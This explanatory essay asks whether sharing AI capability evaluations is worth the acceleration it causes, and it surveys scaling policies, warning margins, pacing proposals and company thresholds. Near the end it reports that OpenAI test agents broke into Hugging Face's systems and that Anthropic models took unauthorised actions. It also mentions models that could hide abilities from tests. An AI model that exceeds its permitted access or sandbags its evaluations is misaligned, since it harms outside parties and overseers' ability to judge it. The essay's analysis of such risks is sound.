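# Whether sharing knowledge of AI capabilities is worth the acceleration it causes

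## The claim and its premises

In November 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, launched two requests for proposals (public invitations to apply for grants) for research on what large language models can do. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Cotra expected the research to shorten "timelines", the time left until AI systems match or surpass human experts at nearly everything. A person's timelines can also shorten when they merely change their mind, but Cotra meant that the systems would arrive sooner. She thought this harmful, other things being equal, because society is not ready for very powerful AI. After surveying AI safety researchers, she went ahead because she judged that the benefits outweigh the harm on average across the possible outcomes, weighted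 by their probability.

Open Philanthropy stated the same judgement briefly in its published call for one of the two programmes. It granted a plausible argument that such work could accelerate dangerous AI, and concluded that the risks were real but smaller than the benefits.

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion that July in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, was deciding how much of its work to publish, and he was urging the team to publish more. He did not claim to have a complete argument. He thought others had not stated the case against sharing very clearly, and he aimed to state the case for it about as clearly as they had. His judgement and Cotra's are not quite independent, because the two are married, as Open Philanthropy disclosed in a note to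 its call.

### What the tests measure

Both cared most about language-model agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model selects an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, and an ordinary program executes it and returns the outcome. This repeats until the task is finished or the attempt fails. A chatbot can draft a simple piece of software, but a working agent could also write the tests, run them, search the web for an error message and try again. Agents also increase the risks, because a chatbot can at most advise someone on how to steal an identity, while a capable agent could carry out the theft.

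Thomas Broadley's *The world if we measure AI catastrophic risk* defines an evaluation as any test of an AI model or of a system that contains one. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent email may still be able to write one, and a test of refusals doesn't measure that ability. For this reason, Open Philanthropy turned away proposals on refusals, values and fairness, and asked how competently agents perform when they do not refuse. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that lets researchers compare systems.

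In 2023, ARC Evals tested whether AI models could replicate autonomously, which meant surviving on a rented server, obtaining money and computing power, and making more copies of themselves. According to its home page that year, staff gave a model tools and a task, such as installing an open-source language model on a remote server, and the model proposed an action. If the action was safe and legal, staff carried it out and gave the model the result. If it could do harm, they made up a realistic result instead. For example, an email meant for a stranger went to a researcher, who wrote the reply. When the model got stuck, staff made small changes to the setup to see if a little help was enough for it to succeed. Trying to bring out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation, and without it a low score is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. ARC Evals found that even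 the best public models failed at fairly basic steps, but it warned that its tests were not yet robust.

The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR now says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about the capabilities of advanced AI, its risks and how well safeguards work. Cotra has since joined its technical staff, so her more recent statements come from someone who does this work for a living.

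### What Cotra set out to fund

The first request was for benchmarks for agents. Open Philanthropy complained that most existing benchmarks put self-contained questions to a chatbot, and that most of the few that tested agents used games or small web errands. Neither kind shows how close an agent is to doing something that matters. The new benchmarks were meant to help researchers predict whether and when agents could replace people in large professions, cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. The hardest tasks were supposed to take a human expert at least a few hours. Applicants could give up low cost, easy scoring and exact repeatability to make the tasks more realistic.

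The second request covered nearly every other kind of evidence. Open Philanthropy's examples include randomised trials of whether language models make workers faster, polls on how people use the models, interviews with companies that deploy agents, and expert forecasts. Cotra (2023) presented both programmes in *Two New Requests for Proposals* as a way to build scientific understanding in a field where some experts expected machines to outperform professionals within decades and others expected a modest impact.

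The benchmark programme closed in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. In February 2026, Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the programme's products included Cybench, a test of offensive hacking skill that now features in many standard evaluations. The broader request drew far less interest, which she put down to the difficulty of measuring anything outside a benchmark. That request did lead to a standing panel of experts and forecasters who make detailed predictions about AI that anyone can later check.

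### What counts as shared knowledge

The dispute concerns four kinds of information that Christiano lists: tasks and frameworks for evaluating agents, the results of evaluating particular agents, discussion of agents' qualitative strengths and weaknesses, and details of agent design that may improve slightly on the state of the art, insofar as these are hard to separate from the results. Separating them is hard because a score means little unless readers know roughly how the testers set up the agent, and a good setup is itself a small advance.

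The list does not include methods for training stronger models. One commenter on the essay wrote that techniques for training the underlying model are bad to share, while evaluations, their results, and ways of prompting an existing model or equipping it with tools are good to share. Open Philanthropy was stricter. It refused proposals whose main purpose was to build a better agent, and tolerated improvements only when they were incidental to establishing a baseline score.

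ARC Evals itself at first published much less than Christiano's list covers. It removed the complete transcripts of its agents' runs, and the more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses, from its August 2023 report on its tests. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* explains that the team's best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk, but that some people who reviewed a draft had significant concerns, and the team preferred to be cautious while there was no consensus. So people who broadly accept the argument can still disagree about which details should be published.

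### The argument in six steps

Neither Cotra nor Christiano numbered their steps, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. People underestimate what AI systems can do, or disagree about it.
2. Measuring capabilities and sharing the results corrects these beliefs.
3. Corrected beliefs lead to precautions tied to what systems can do.
4. The same knowledge speeds up AI development.
5. Earlier arrival of powerful AI is harmful, because society is not ready.
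6. The gain from the precautions is greater than the loss from the earlier arrival.

The first premise combines two different concerns. Christiano worries mainly that developers who underestimate their own systems will protect them too little. Open Philanthropy stressed disagreement. It wanted benchmarks on which a high score would make a sceptic more open to the possibility of extreme risks, and a low score would make a worried expert less worried, at least for the time being. Better measurement would then sometimes support fewer precautions, which is a reason to trust it but makes its benefit harder to add up.

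There is decent evidence for both complaints. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York on which seven or eight of about ten speakers thought it more likely than not that AI would do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight of them also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When she pressed them on the tension, they retreated to a much milder idea of such an AI. So part of the disagreement is about what words mean, which test scores can't settle.

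Specialists also underestimate AI capabilities. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task, in skilled-human working time, that the best model completes about half the time. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. She recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), on Planned Obsolescence, that a model released that February measured about 12 hours and that she no longer found her forecast plausible. The measurement was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the same model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. This is one forecaster misjudging the pace of progress, which is not quite the same as a developer misjudging a system it already has, but it shows an informed person changing her mind within weeks because of a published measurement.

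Measurement is less certain to do this for people who start far apart. Open Philanthropy itself noted that in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, sceptical and concerned experts had made the same forecasts for well-known question-and-answer benchmarks but still disagreed about the danger. Open Philanthropy took this as a reason to build harder and more realistic tests. One could also conclude that the experts disagree about what any score implies. By 2026 Cotra had moved some way towards that second reading. She told 80,000 Hours that she did not expect benchmarks alone to make anyone sound the alarm, because each time systems reach the top of one, researchers build a harder one. She also wanted evidence of real productivity.

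The third premise may need less agreement than this suggests. METR (2024) describes responsible development as a capability evaluation together with a protocol for precautions that depend on its results. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer agrees in advance to pause training or improve security if its systems cross a stated threshold. Two people with very different timelines can sign the same commitment, since the one who thinks the threshold is far off doesn't expect it to require anything soon. They still have to agree on the test and keep the commitment when a system fails it.

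The argument starts to work against itself at the fourth premise. Cotra thought that better measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their designs more efficiently. Christiano names much the same two routes. In the first, measurements correct investors' beliefs in the same way that they correct regulators' beliefs. So anyone who thinks published results change minds a great deal needs to explain why they would influence cautious people more than eager ones. Christiano's explanation is that people who build language models already have a good intuitive picture of them, so published results mostly inform people outside the field. That is plausible for engineers, but less obviously true of investors.

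Most of the premises are empirical. What people believe about AI, whether test results change those beliefs, whether precautions follow and whether investment follows are matters of fact, even if some are hard to measure. The fifth premise mixes fact and value. How prepared society is, and how much safer a delay would make it, are factual questions, but weighing that safety against the cures and wealth that the delay would postpone requires a value judgment. The sixth premise does too, because it requires an estimate of two effects, for which Christiano offered rough numbers, and a view on how much a reduced chance of catastrophe is worth.

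The fourth and fifth premises are concessions to the opponent. If published measurements didn't speed up AI, or if its earlier arrival were harmless, the case for sharing would be stronger. But the benefit of sharing depends on the first three premises all being true. If people learn the truth about a system and then do nothing, sharing still causes acceleration, with no benefit to offset it.

### Two claims it is not

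Cotra starts from the premise that acceleration does harm, so the argument is not a defence of faster AI. Christiano thought further acceleration in 2023 was negative in expectation, and he would strongly discourage anyone from speeding up agents to improve safety. But he argued that progress on agents in particular might be neutral or mildly good, because agents work in steps that people can read. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay disagreed, arguing that the fastest way to better agents is to train them end to end in complicated environments, which yields nothing easy to audit. The same commenter still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. The view about sharing, which is the one that matters here, does not depend on the view about agents.

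Much of the disagreement between accelerationists and people worried about catastrophe is about what will happen if nobody interferes, which measurement could inform. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that reasonable accelerationists expect the benefits of AI to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35, while people worried about catastrophe expect an upheaval within a few years or less and would like to stretch that to perhaps ten. ARC Evals took neither side, and described its purpose as assessing risks accurately rather than arguing for faster or slower progress.

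The argument doesn't imply that all AI research should be open. ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* warns that publishing the full details of the team's own methods could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. The disclosures Cotra wishes for in 2026 are ambitious, but they would show a rival how far ahead a company was, not how to train its model. She would like companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months, including scores for unreleased systems, and to report what share of their code changes AI systems both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. She prefers publication to a confidential report because a small government office could struggle to interpret the figures quickly, and outside experts could help.

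## How measurement makes precautions possible

Cotra and Christiano's argument depends on test results leading to precautions. The most direct way to arrange this is to choose the precautions before the results come in, as an if-then commitment does. Holden Karnofsky worked through one such commitment in detail in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

The idea took shape a year earlier in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer that adopts a responsible scaling policy states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop deploying or improving its systems until its protections are adequate. METR credits much of the idea to Christiano, who also argued for sharing knowledge of capabilities, and these policies are the main way to use that knowledge. Anthropic (2023), which develops Claude, put the first such policy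 into effect in September 2023. Commitments and rules of this kind are capability-gated precautions, or gates for short.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A developer must first define the dangerous ability precisely enough to test for it. Karnofsky's example is a model that could take a human expert's place in advising someone on how to make a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model has the dangerous ability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) lists nine candidate abilities, including hacking, manipulating people, building new AI systems and recognising when someone is testing the model. Karnofsky thinks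 the approach works poorly for some harms that are hard to anticipate, especially those that build up through many small incidents.

The next step is to test the model. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody could run it. Researchers can get closer by having volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless pathogen, though this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI in a chat to see where novices need help, then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions.

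Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were simpler still, such as sets of questions about biology. They are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, so the developer can clear it. A model that does well may or may not be able to, so the developer needs to test it further. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers, brings in a fuller set of measures if a model scores above a cautious limit on cheap benchmarks. A low score can be misleading if the testers did a poor job of elicitation, and a high score can be misleading because the model may have memorised the answers to similar questions during training.

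The developer then sets the capability threshold somewhat below the level it fears and states which safeguards are required once a model reaches it. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely following the biosafety levels of laboratories, and put its own best model at level 2. A model at level 3 would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Before training one, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and governments could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying one, Anthropic had to have leading experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model. Security matters even if a model refuses every harmful request, because a thief could train the model to stop refusing.

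Anthropic committed to testing for the next level every three months and whenever "effective compute" grew fourfold during training. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. If a developer doubles its computing power and also halves the amount it needs to reach a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The policy also set out what Anthropic would do if a model crossed the threshold. If the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a new test and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether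 to delete them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers while it assessed the existing uses.

### How early the warning must come

If an ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build, the ability will double twice before they are ready. The warning therefore has to come when the model is at a quarter of the dangerous level. The warning level must be lower if tests are infrequent, because a model can cross it the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. It must also be lower if the tests don't draw out the model's full ability, because the model is then more capable than its score indicates.

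The warning level is the dangerous level multiplied by *e* × 2^(−(*L* + *T*)/*d*), where *L* is the time the safeguards take, *T* is the longest gap between tests, *d* is the doubling time and *e* is the share of the model's true ability that the tests bring out. The table applies this to an invented case in which a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours.

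| Assumptions | Warning level as a share of the dangerous level | Warning level in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months, constant testing, full elicitation | 25% | 10 |
| The same, but with a test every three months | about 15% | about 6 |
| A test every three months that brings out half the ability | about 7% | about 3 |
| Constant testing and full elicitation, but doubling every two months | about 6% | 2.5 |

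Anthropic set its margin to cover the gap between tests. It aimed to place the warning level so that a model would need six times more effective compute to reach the level of real concern, and it tested at every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model just misses the warning level at one test and has almost four times the effective compute at the next, but it would still need about 1.5 times more to reach the level of real concern. The margin doesn't cover the time it takes to build safeguards, because Anthropic intended to pause while it built them. A developer that isn't willing to pause needs the much larger margin in the table.

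A larger margin leads to more false alarms, because a lower warning level flags more harmless models. METR worried in 2023 that nobody might be able to build tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. A developer can reduce the margin it needs by forecasting when its models will have the dangerous ability. It can then hire security staff and start work before any test gives a warning, which leaves less to do once one does.

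### Other triggers

A developer or government could instead require safeguards from a fixed date. Such a rule needs no tests, but it relies entirely on a forecast. Suppose an ability is expected to double every four months and to become dangerous after growing 64-fold, so the rule requires safeguards in two years. If the ability doubles every three months, it becomes dangerous after 18 months, half a year before the safeguards are required. If progress is slower than expected, developers pay for safeguards they don't yet need.

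Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a more responsive trigger. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) describes compute thresholds as an input-based proxy that regulators often use to decide which models need more scrutiny. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so the rule can apply before the model exists, which is impossible with a test of the finished model. But the same compute produces more capable models as methods improve, so a fixed threshold gradually stops corresponding to the same level of danger. It also doesn't account for capabilities a model gains after training from better tools. Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for testing a model, but a poor basis for deciding which safeguards it needs.

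The third alternative is to apply the precautions to everything at once, as a general pause would, which doesn't depend on tests or on guessing which abilities will be dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its scaling policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should ask developers to write that condition into a scaling policy. One reader replied that any set of tests will be insufficient at some point, and that people shouldn't expect to find out how they fall short until something goes wrong. On this view, a developer also needs strong evidence that there are no unforeseen catastrophic dangers, and should pause without it.

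Karnofsky concedes much of this. He thinks evaluators will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability, and that gates may never be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent. Developers can combine the approaches. Anthropic applied some security and misuse precautions to all its current models and reserved only the expensive ones for models that reached a threshold.

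### Why people who disagree can support a gate

A gate places little burden on developers until a model nears the threshold, so people who disagree widely about how fast AI will advance can support it. Hubinger adds that companies and governments are much more willing to give up possible future profits than present ones. He also thinks a gate creates less conflict with advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, because models below the threshold stay unrestricted.

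The same feature is a weakness, because a sceptic who signs when the threshold seems remote hasn't accepted the burden of reaching it and may look for a way out when it arrives. Another reader complained to Hubinger that the 2023 commitments were vague about which tests developers would run and what would follow, and pointed out that METR let developers continue if less careful rivals were pressing ahead. But METR required such a developer to exhaust the alternatives first, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then to say openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

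A gate also doesn't entirely remove the disagreement about speed. Two people who agree that AI becomes dangerous when it can do a 40-hour task will still choose different warning levels if one expects ability to double every four months and the other every two months. But they can measure the recent doubling time and adjust the margin between the warning level and the danger level, so they have less to argue about.

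### What changed beliefs add

Christiano expected knowledge of capabilities to reduce risk even without a formal gate, and described three main ways it could. The first is by correcting developers who underestimate their own systems, the problem that worried him most. Arguments about how much a company should spend on security are largely about how much harm a stolen model could do, which depends on its capabilities.

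The second route is government policy. Christiano thought evidence about capabilities would be one of the main things that influenced policymakers, unless there was a dramatic incident such as an AI system taking over a data centre. He expected this evidence to matter more to policymakers than to investors or researchers.

Careful developers may base their precautions on the assumption that a model can't distinguish a test from real use, or can't find a way around human control. If they are wrong, the precautions can fail without anyone noticing. Gates that rely on test results are also at risk, because a model that recognises a test could hide its ability. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a model at its fourth safety level might do so. Hubinger was more confident that testers could measure capabilities reliably by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on the task in question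 so that any hidden ability shows up.

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study of how much evaluation results might change people's beliefs. They surveyed 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general. One question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

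The participants then gave new forecasts assuming certain test results. If AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Beating humans at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, would have given either group little new information, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

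Superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for each, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap didn't close.

The study had only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and METR calls its results suggestive. People may also change their minds less than they predict. But the results fit the 2022 tournament, in which the two camps agreed about benchmarks and disagreed about danger. They suggest that measurement can help people agree on how fast AI is advancing even if they still disagree about what to do. That is a reason to agree on the safeguards in advance, since sceptics may still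 doubt they are needed after seeing a test result.

### Who needs to know the results

A developer can enforce its own gate using test results it keeps private. Anthropic promised to give its board the results promptly, and to publish them after deployment where possible, sometimes with a delay. A regulator could also enforce a gate using confidential results. If gates required nothing more, they would be a reason to test models but not to publish the results, and society could have the precautions without much of the acceleration that publishing causes.

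Outsiders find it hard to trust a private gate because they can't tell whether the developer tested the model properly or relaxed the threshold when it became inconvenient. This is why METR wanted outsiders to be able to criticise developers' policies and verify that developers were following them. Some gates also work only if rivals learn what a developer has found. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that all frontier developers pause certain work whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The others would need to know about the discovery, but not how the model worked.

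Belfield considers which details companies should share before they begin training a model, and with whom. A company could say publicly that its security meets its commitments, for example, but tell only its government which measures it has taken, since a full description would help attackers. He finds it harder to decide who should see the capability levels a company expects. Publishing them would let outsiders prepare and hold the company to its predictions, but would also give competitors insight into its plans.

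The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, generally favours publication. In a 2026 report, it asked companies to publish how well their internal models perform, how often people review those models' work, and how far ahead the models are of those on sale. It argued that outside experts could then improve the forecasts that policy depends on, and that leading companies probably already know most of the general technical findings. But it opposed making these disclosures compulsory, and accepted that some breakthroughs should be disclosed only to the government.

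The need to operate gates is therefore a reason to publish the thresholds, the results and enough about the testing for outsiders to judge it. It is a weaker reason to publish the test questions, which can end up in training data and spoil the test, or the details of how to build a better agent. Christiano's list of what to share includes both tasks and some details of agent design, so his case for sharing those depends more on changing beliefs than on operating gates.

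### Gates on automated AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "pace" automated AI development. They feared that AI systems would soon do most of the work of building their successors. This would be a particular problem for the gates of 2023, because if automation halves the doubling time, eight months to prepare after a warning would become four. The heads of several companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have also said they would support managing the pace.

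IFP proposes an if-then rule for pacing. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences against misuse, or getting existing AI into wider use. Research could continue, perhaps still faster than today. IFP does not claim that this response is justified yet. It notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a faster trend with its Mythos models, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

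AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) goes further and sets out four options:

1. A temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish.
3. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
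4. A limit on the risk that each company may create, as judged by independent assessors, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The paper expresses confidence that strict pacing should start at about the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its authors' median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030, and some of them would start strict pacing now. Capability measurements serve a different purpose here than in a scaling policy. Under the second option, the government would use them to track how fast AI was improving and adjust the minimum shares accordingly, somewhat as a central bank adjusts interest rates.

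The options differ in how much judgement they require. Auditors can check how a company uses its computing power, but AI Futures Project expects fixed shares of that power to gain most of their time early on, when systems are weaker and extra time is less useful. A limit on risk would target the right thing, but it would depend on assessors who can estimate that risk and resist pressure from the companies, and a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. The nine-month rule avoids some of these problems because auditors would only need to know a model's age and be able to tell which of its work counts as AI research. The rule also slows progress most if automation turns out to be powerful, so people who doubt it will be powerful have less reason to object.

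## Whether precautions follow when thresholds are reached

A capability threshold reduces risk only if people act when a model reaches it. In 2023, Nate Soares doubted that they would. He was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. When Cotra asked him about her plan to fund better measurements, he replied that there was a good chance evaluations would give people a false sense of security and miss the real problems. Even if the tests measured the right things, he thought there might be nothing useful to do with the results.

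Soares knew of no workable plan for what to do once people realise that dangerous capabilities have arrived, and he predicted one of two outcomes. Developers might continue until disaster struck, perhaps after training a model until their inspection tools no longer showed warning signs. Such training can teach a model to hide a problem without removing it. Alternatively, people would realise how much trouble they were in, slow down drastically and look for another route to advanced technology, perhaps by emulating human brains on computers, or at least by building AI with very different methods.

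He therefore wanted people to start work at once on setting hard limits on the capabilities of today's kind of AI and on developing alternatives to it. The alternatives would only have to compete with what individuals can do on home computers, presumably because limits on large companies wouldn't reach hobbyists. He accepted that evaluations could help people set sensible limits and check that everyone kept to them, but he didn't expect people to use them that way. He was undecided about whether Cotra's programme would do more good than harm.

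A commenter in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that developers can find a reasonable balance between false alarms and missed warnings as long as a missed warning isn't catastrophic. The commenter worried that years of success with these lesser risks could give people a false sense of security about using the same methods on much more powerful systems, where one missed warning might be catastrophic.

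The best reply starts from Soares's concession that people probably need to see what AI systems can do whatever strategy they choose. Nobody can enforce a limit on capabilities without measuring them, or slow down for a danger they learn of too late. A plan can also be useful without solving the whole problem, if it gives people time to build particular safeguards. *Coordinated Pausing* describes such a plan, in which developers pause, analyse the dangerous capability, put precautions in place, and resume only if they meet stated safety thresholds. In the weakest version, only public pressure holds them to it. So the reply succeeds only if companies stop, or at least change course, when test results warrant it.

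### Thresholds that changed what companies did

Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It built classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous content. In a 2026 review of its policy, the company says that having to meet its own standard pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers, and that the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy, and some companies now run similar classifiers. Anthropic has an interest in praising its policy, but its 2023 commitment did lead to a working safeguard two years later.

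Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet in the same month. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the security rules for level 3 stopped covering sophisticated insiders and any employee working for a hostile state. Previously, they had excluded only the most sophisticated of the state's recruits. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards than from theft by the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but a developer that revises a requirement just as it falls due can't easily show that convenience wasn't part of the reason.

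OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its counterpart to a scaling policy, has two main thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, applying the label to its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. It still launched the model and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each later launch. The High threshold therefore changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it.

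The Critical threshold had a larger effect. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, its next major model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

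OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. It withheld Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from everyone except a small group of testers. It planned to give access to people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but set no date. Other customers would get a version with stronger refusals and monitoring, and AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September. About four weeks passed between the first suspicion and the start of the release, and only the restriction on hacking was open-ended.

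The precautions were burdensome enough that OpenAI probably didn't adopt them only for appearances. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

But OpenAI itself judged both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra doesn't refuse. The warning also came late. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, yet OpenAI had to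 stop work that lacked them after Astra already seemed to have the ability. The company had left little or no margin to get the safeguards ready in time.

Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The Next Web describes it as a version of the company's Mythos model that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Both companies restricted dangerous uses and sold access to the model for other uses. These restrictions are a precaution against misuse by customers, but they do much less to limit what a model might do inside the company that built it.

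### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic's original policy also promised a pause if safeguards weren't ready in time. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this much more demanding commitment. The policy now lists Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on its rivals, separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

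Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The working test for these is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It has no commitment to delay if one rival is close behind and careless, which is the situation that people who worry about a race fear most.

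Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* much the same. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen when it rewrote the policy. It withdrew the promise before the promise had forced it to stop, because it expected that keeping it would become harmful.

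The difficulty of the safeguards seems to have mattered too. The company was able to put its level 3 safeguards in place alone, but it says the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cites a report on protecting model weights from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Meeting RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking agencies, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

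Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy. In October 2024 it stopped treating early signs of autonomous replication as enough to trigger level 3, because it no longer thought the ability was dangerous enough, at the threshold it had set, to need level 3 safeguards. Those signs would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to write the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Each change had a defensible reason, and a rule written in 2023 could easily have required precautions that did little for safety. But sceptics who expect developers to adjust thresholds as they approach them can point to several examples.

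Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act. In its review, it reports that this happened to some extent, but much less than expected, partly because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and partly because policymakers had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. California, New York and the EU did borrow from the scaling policies when they wrote their rules, so the policies influenced law even though individual test results mostly didn't.

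In the policy's favour, Anthropic kept its level 3 protections and now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports must address any gap between the company's precautions and those it recommends to the industry, so outsiders can at least see how far it falls short. Anthropic also made clear in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It did pause that summer, though no capability threshold required it to.

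### Pauses that followed incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. The table lists the interruptions that followed. It draws on OpenAI's accounts, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), and *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

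| Company | What it stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face break-in | Until staff had checked each kind of run |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release | The break-in, together with the suspicion about Astra | Two weeks |
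| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two causes | Until 28 August |
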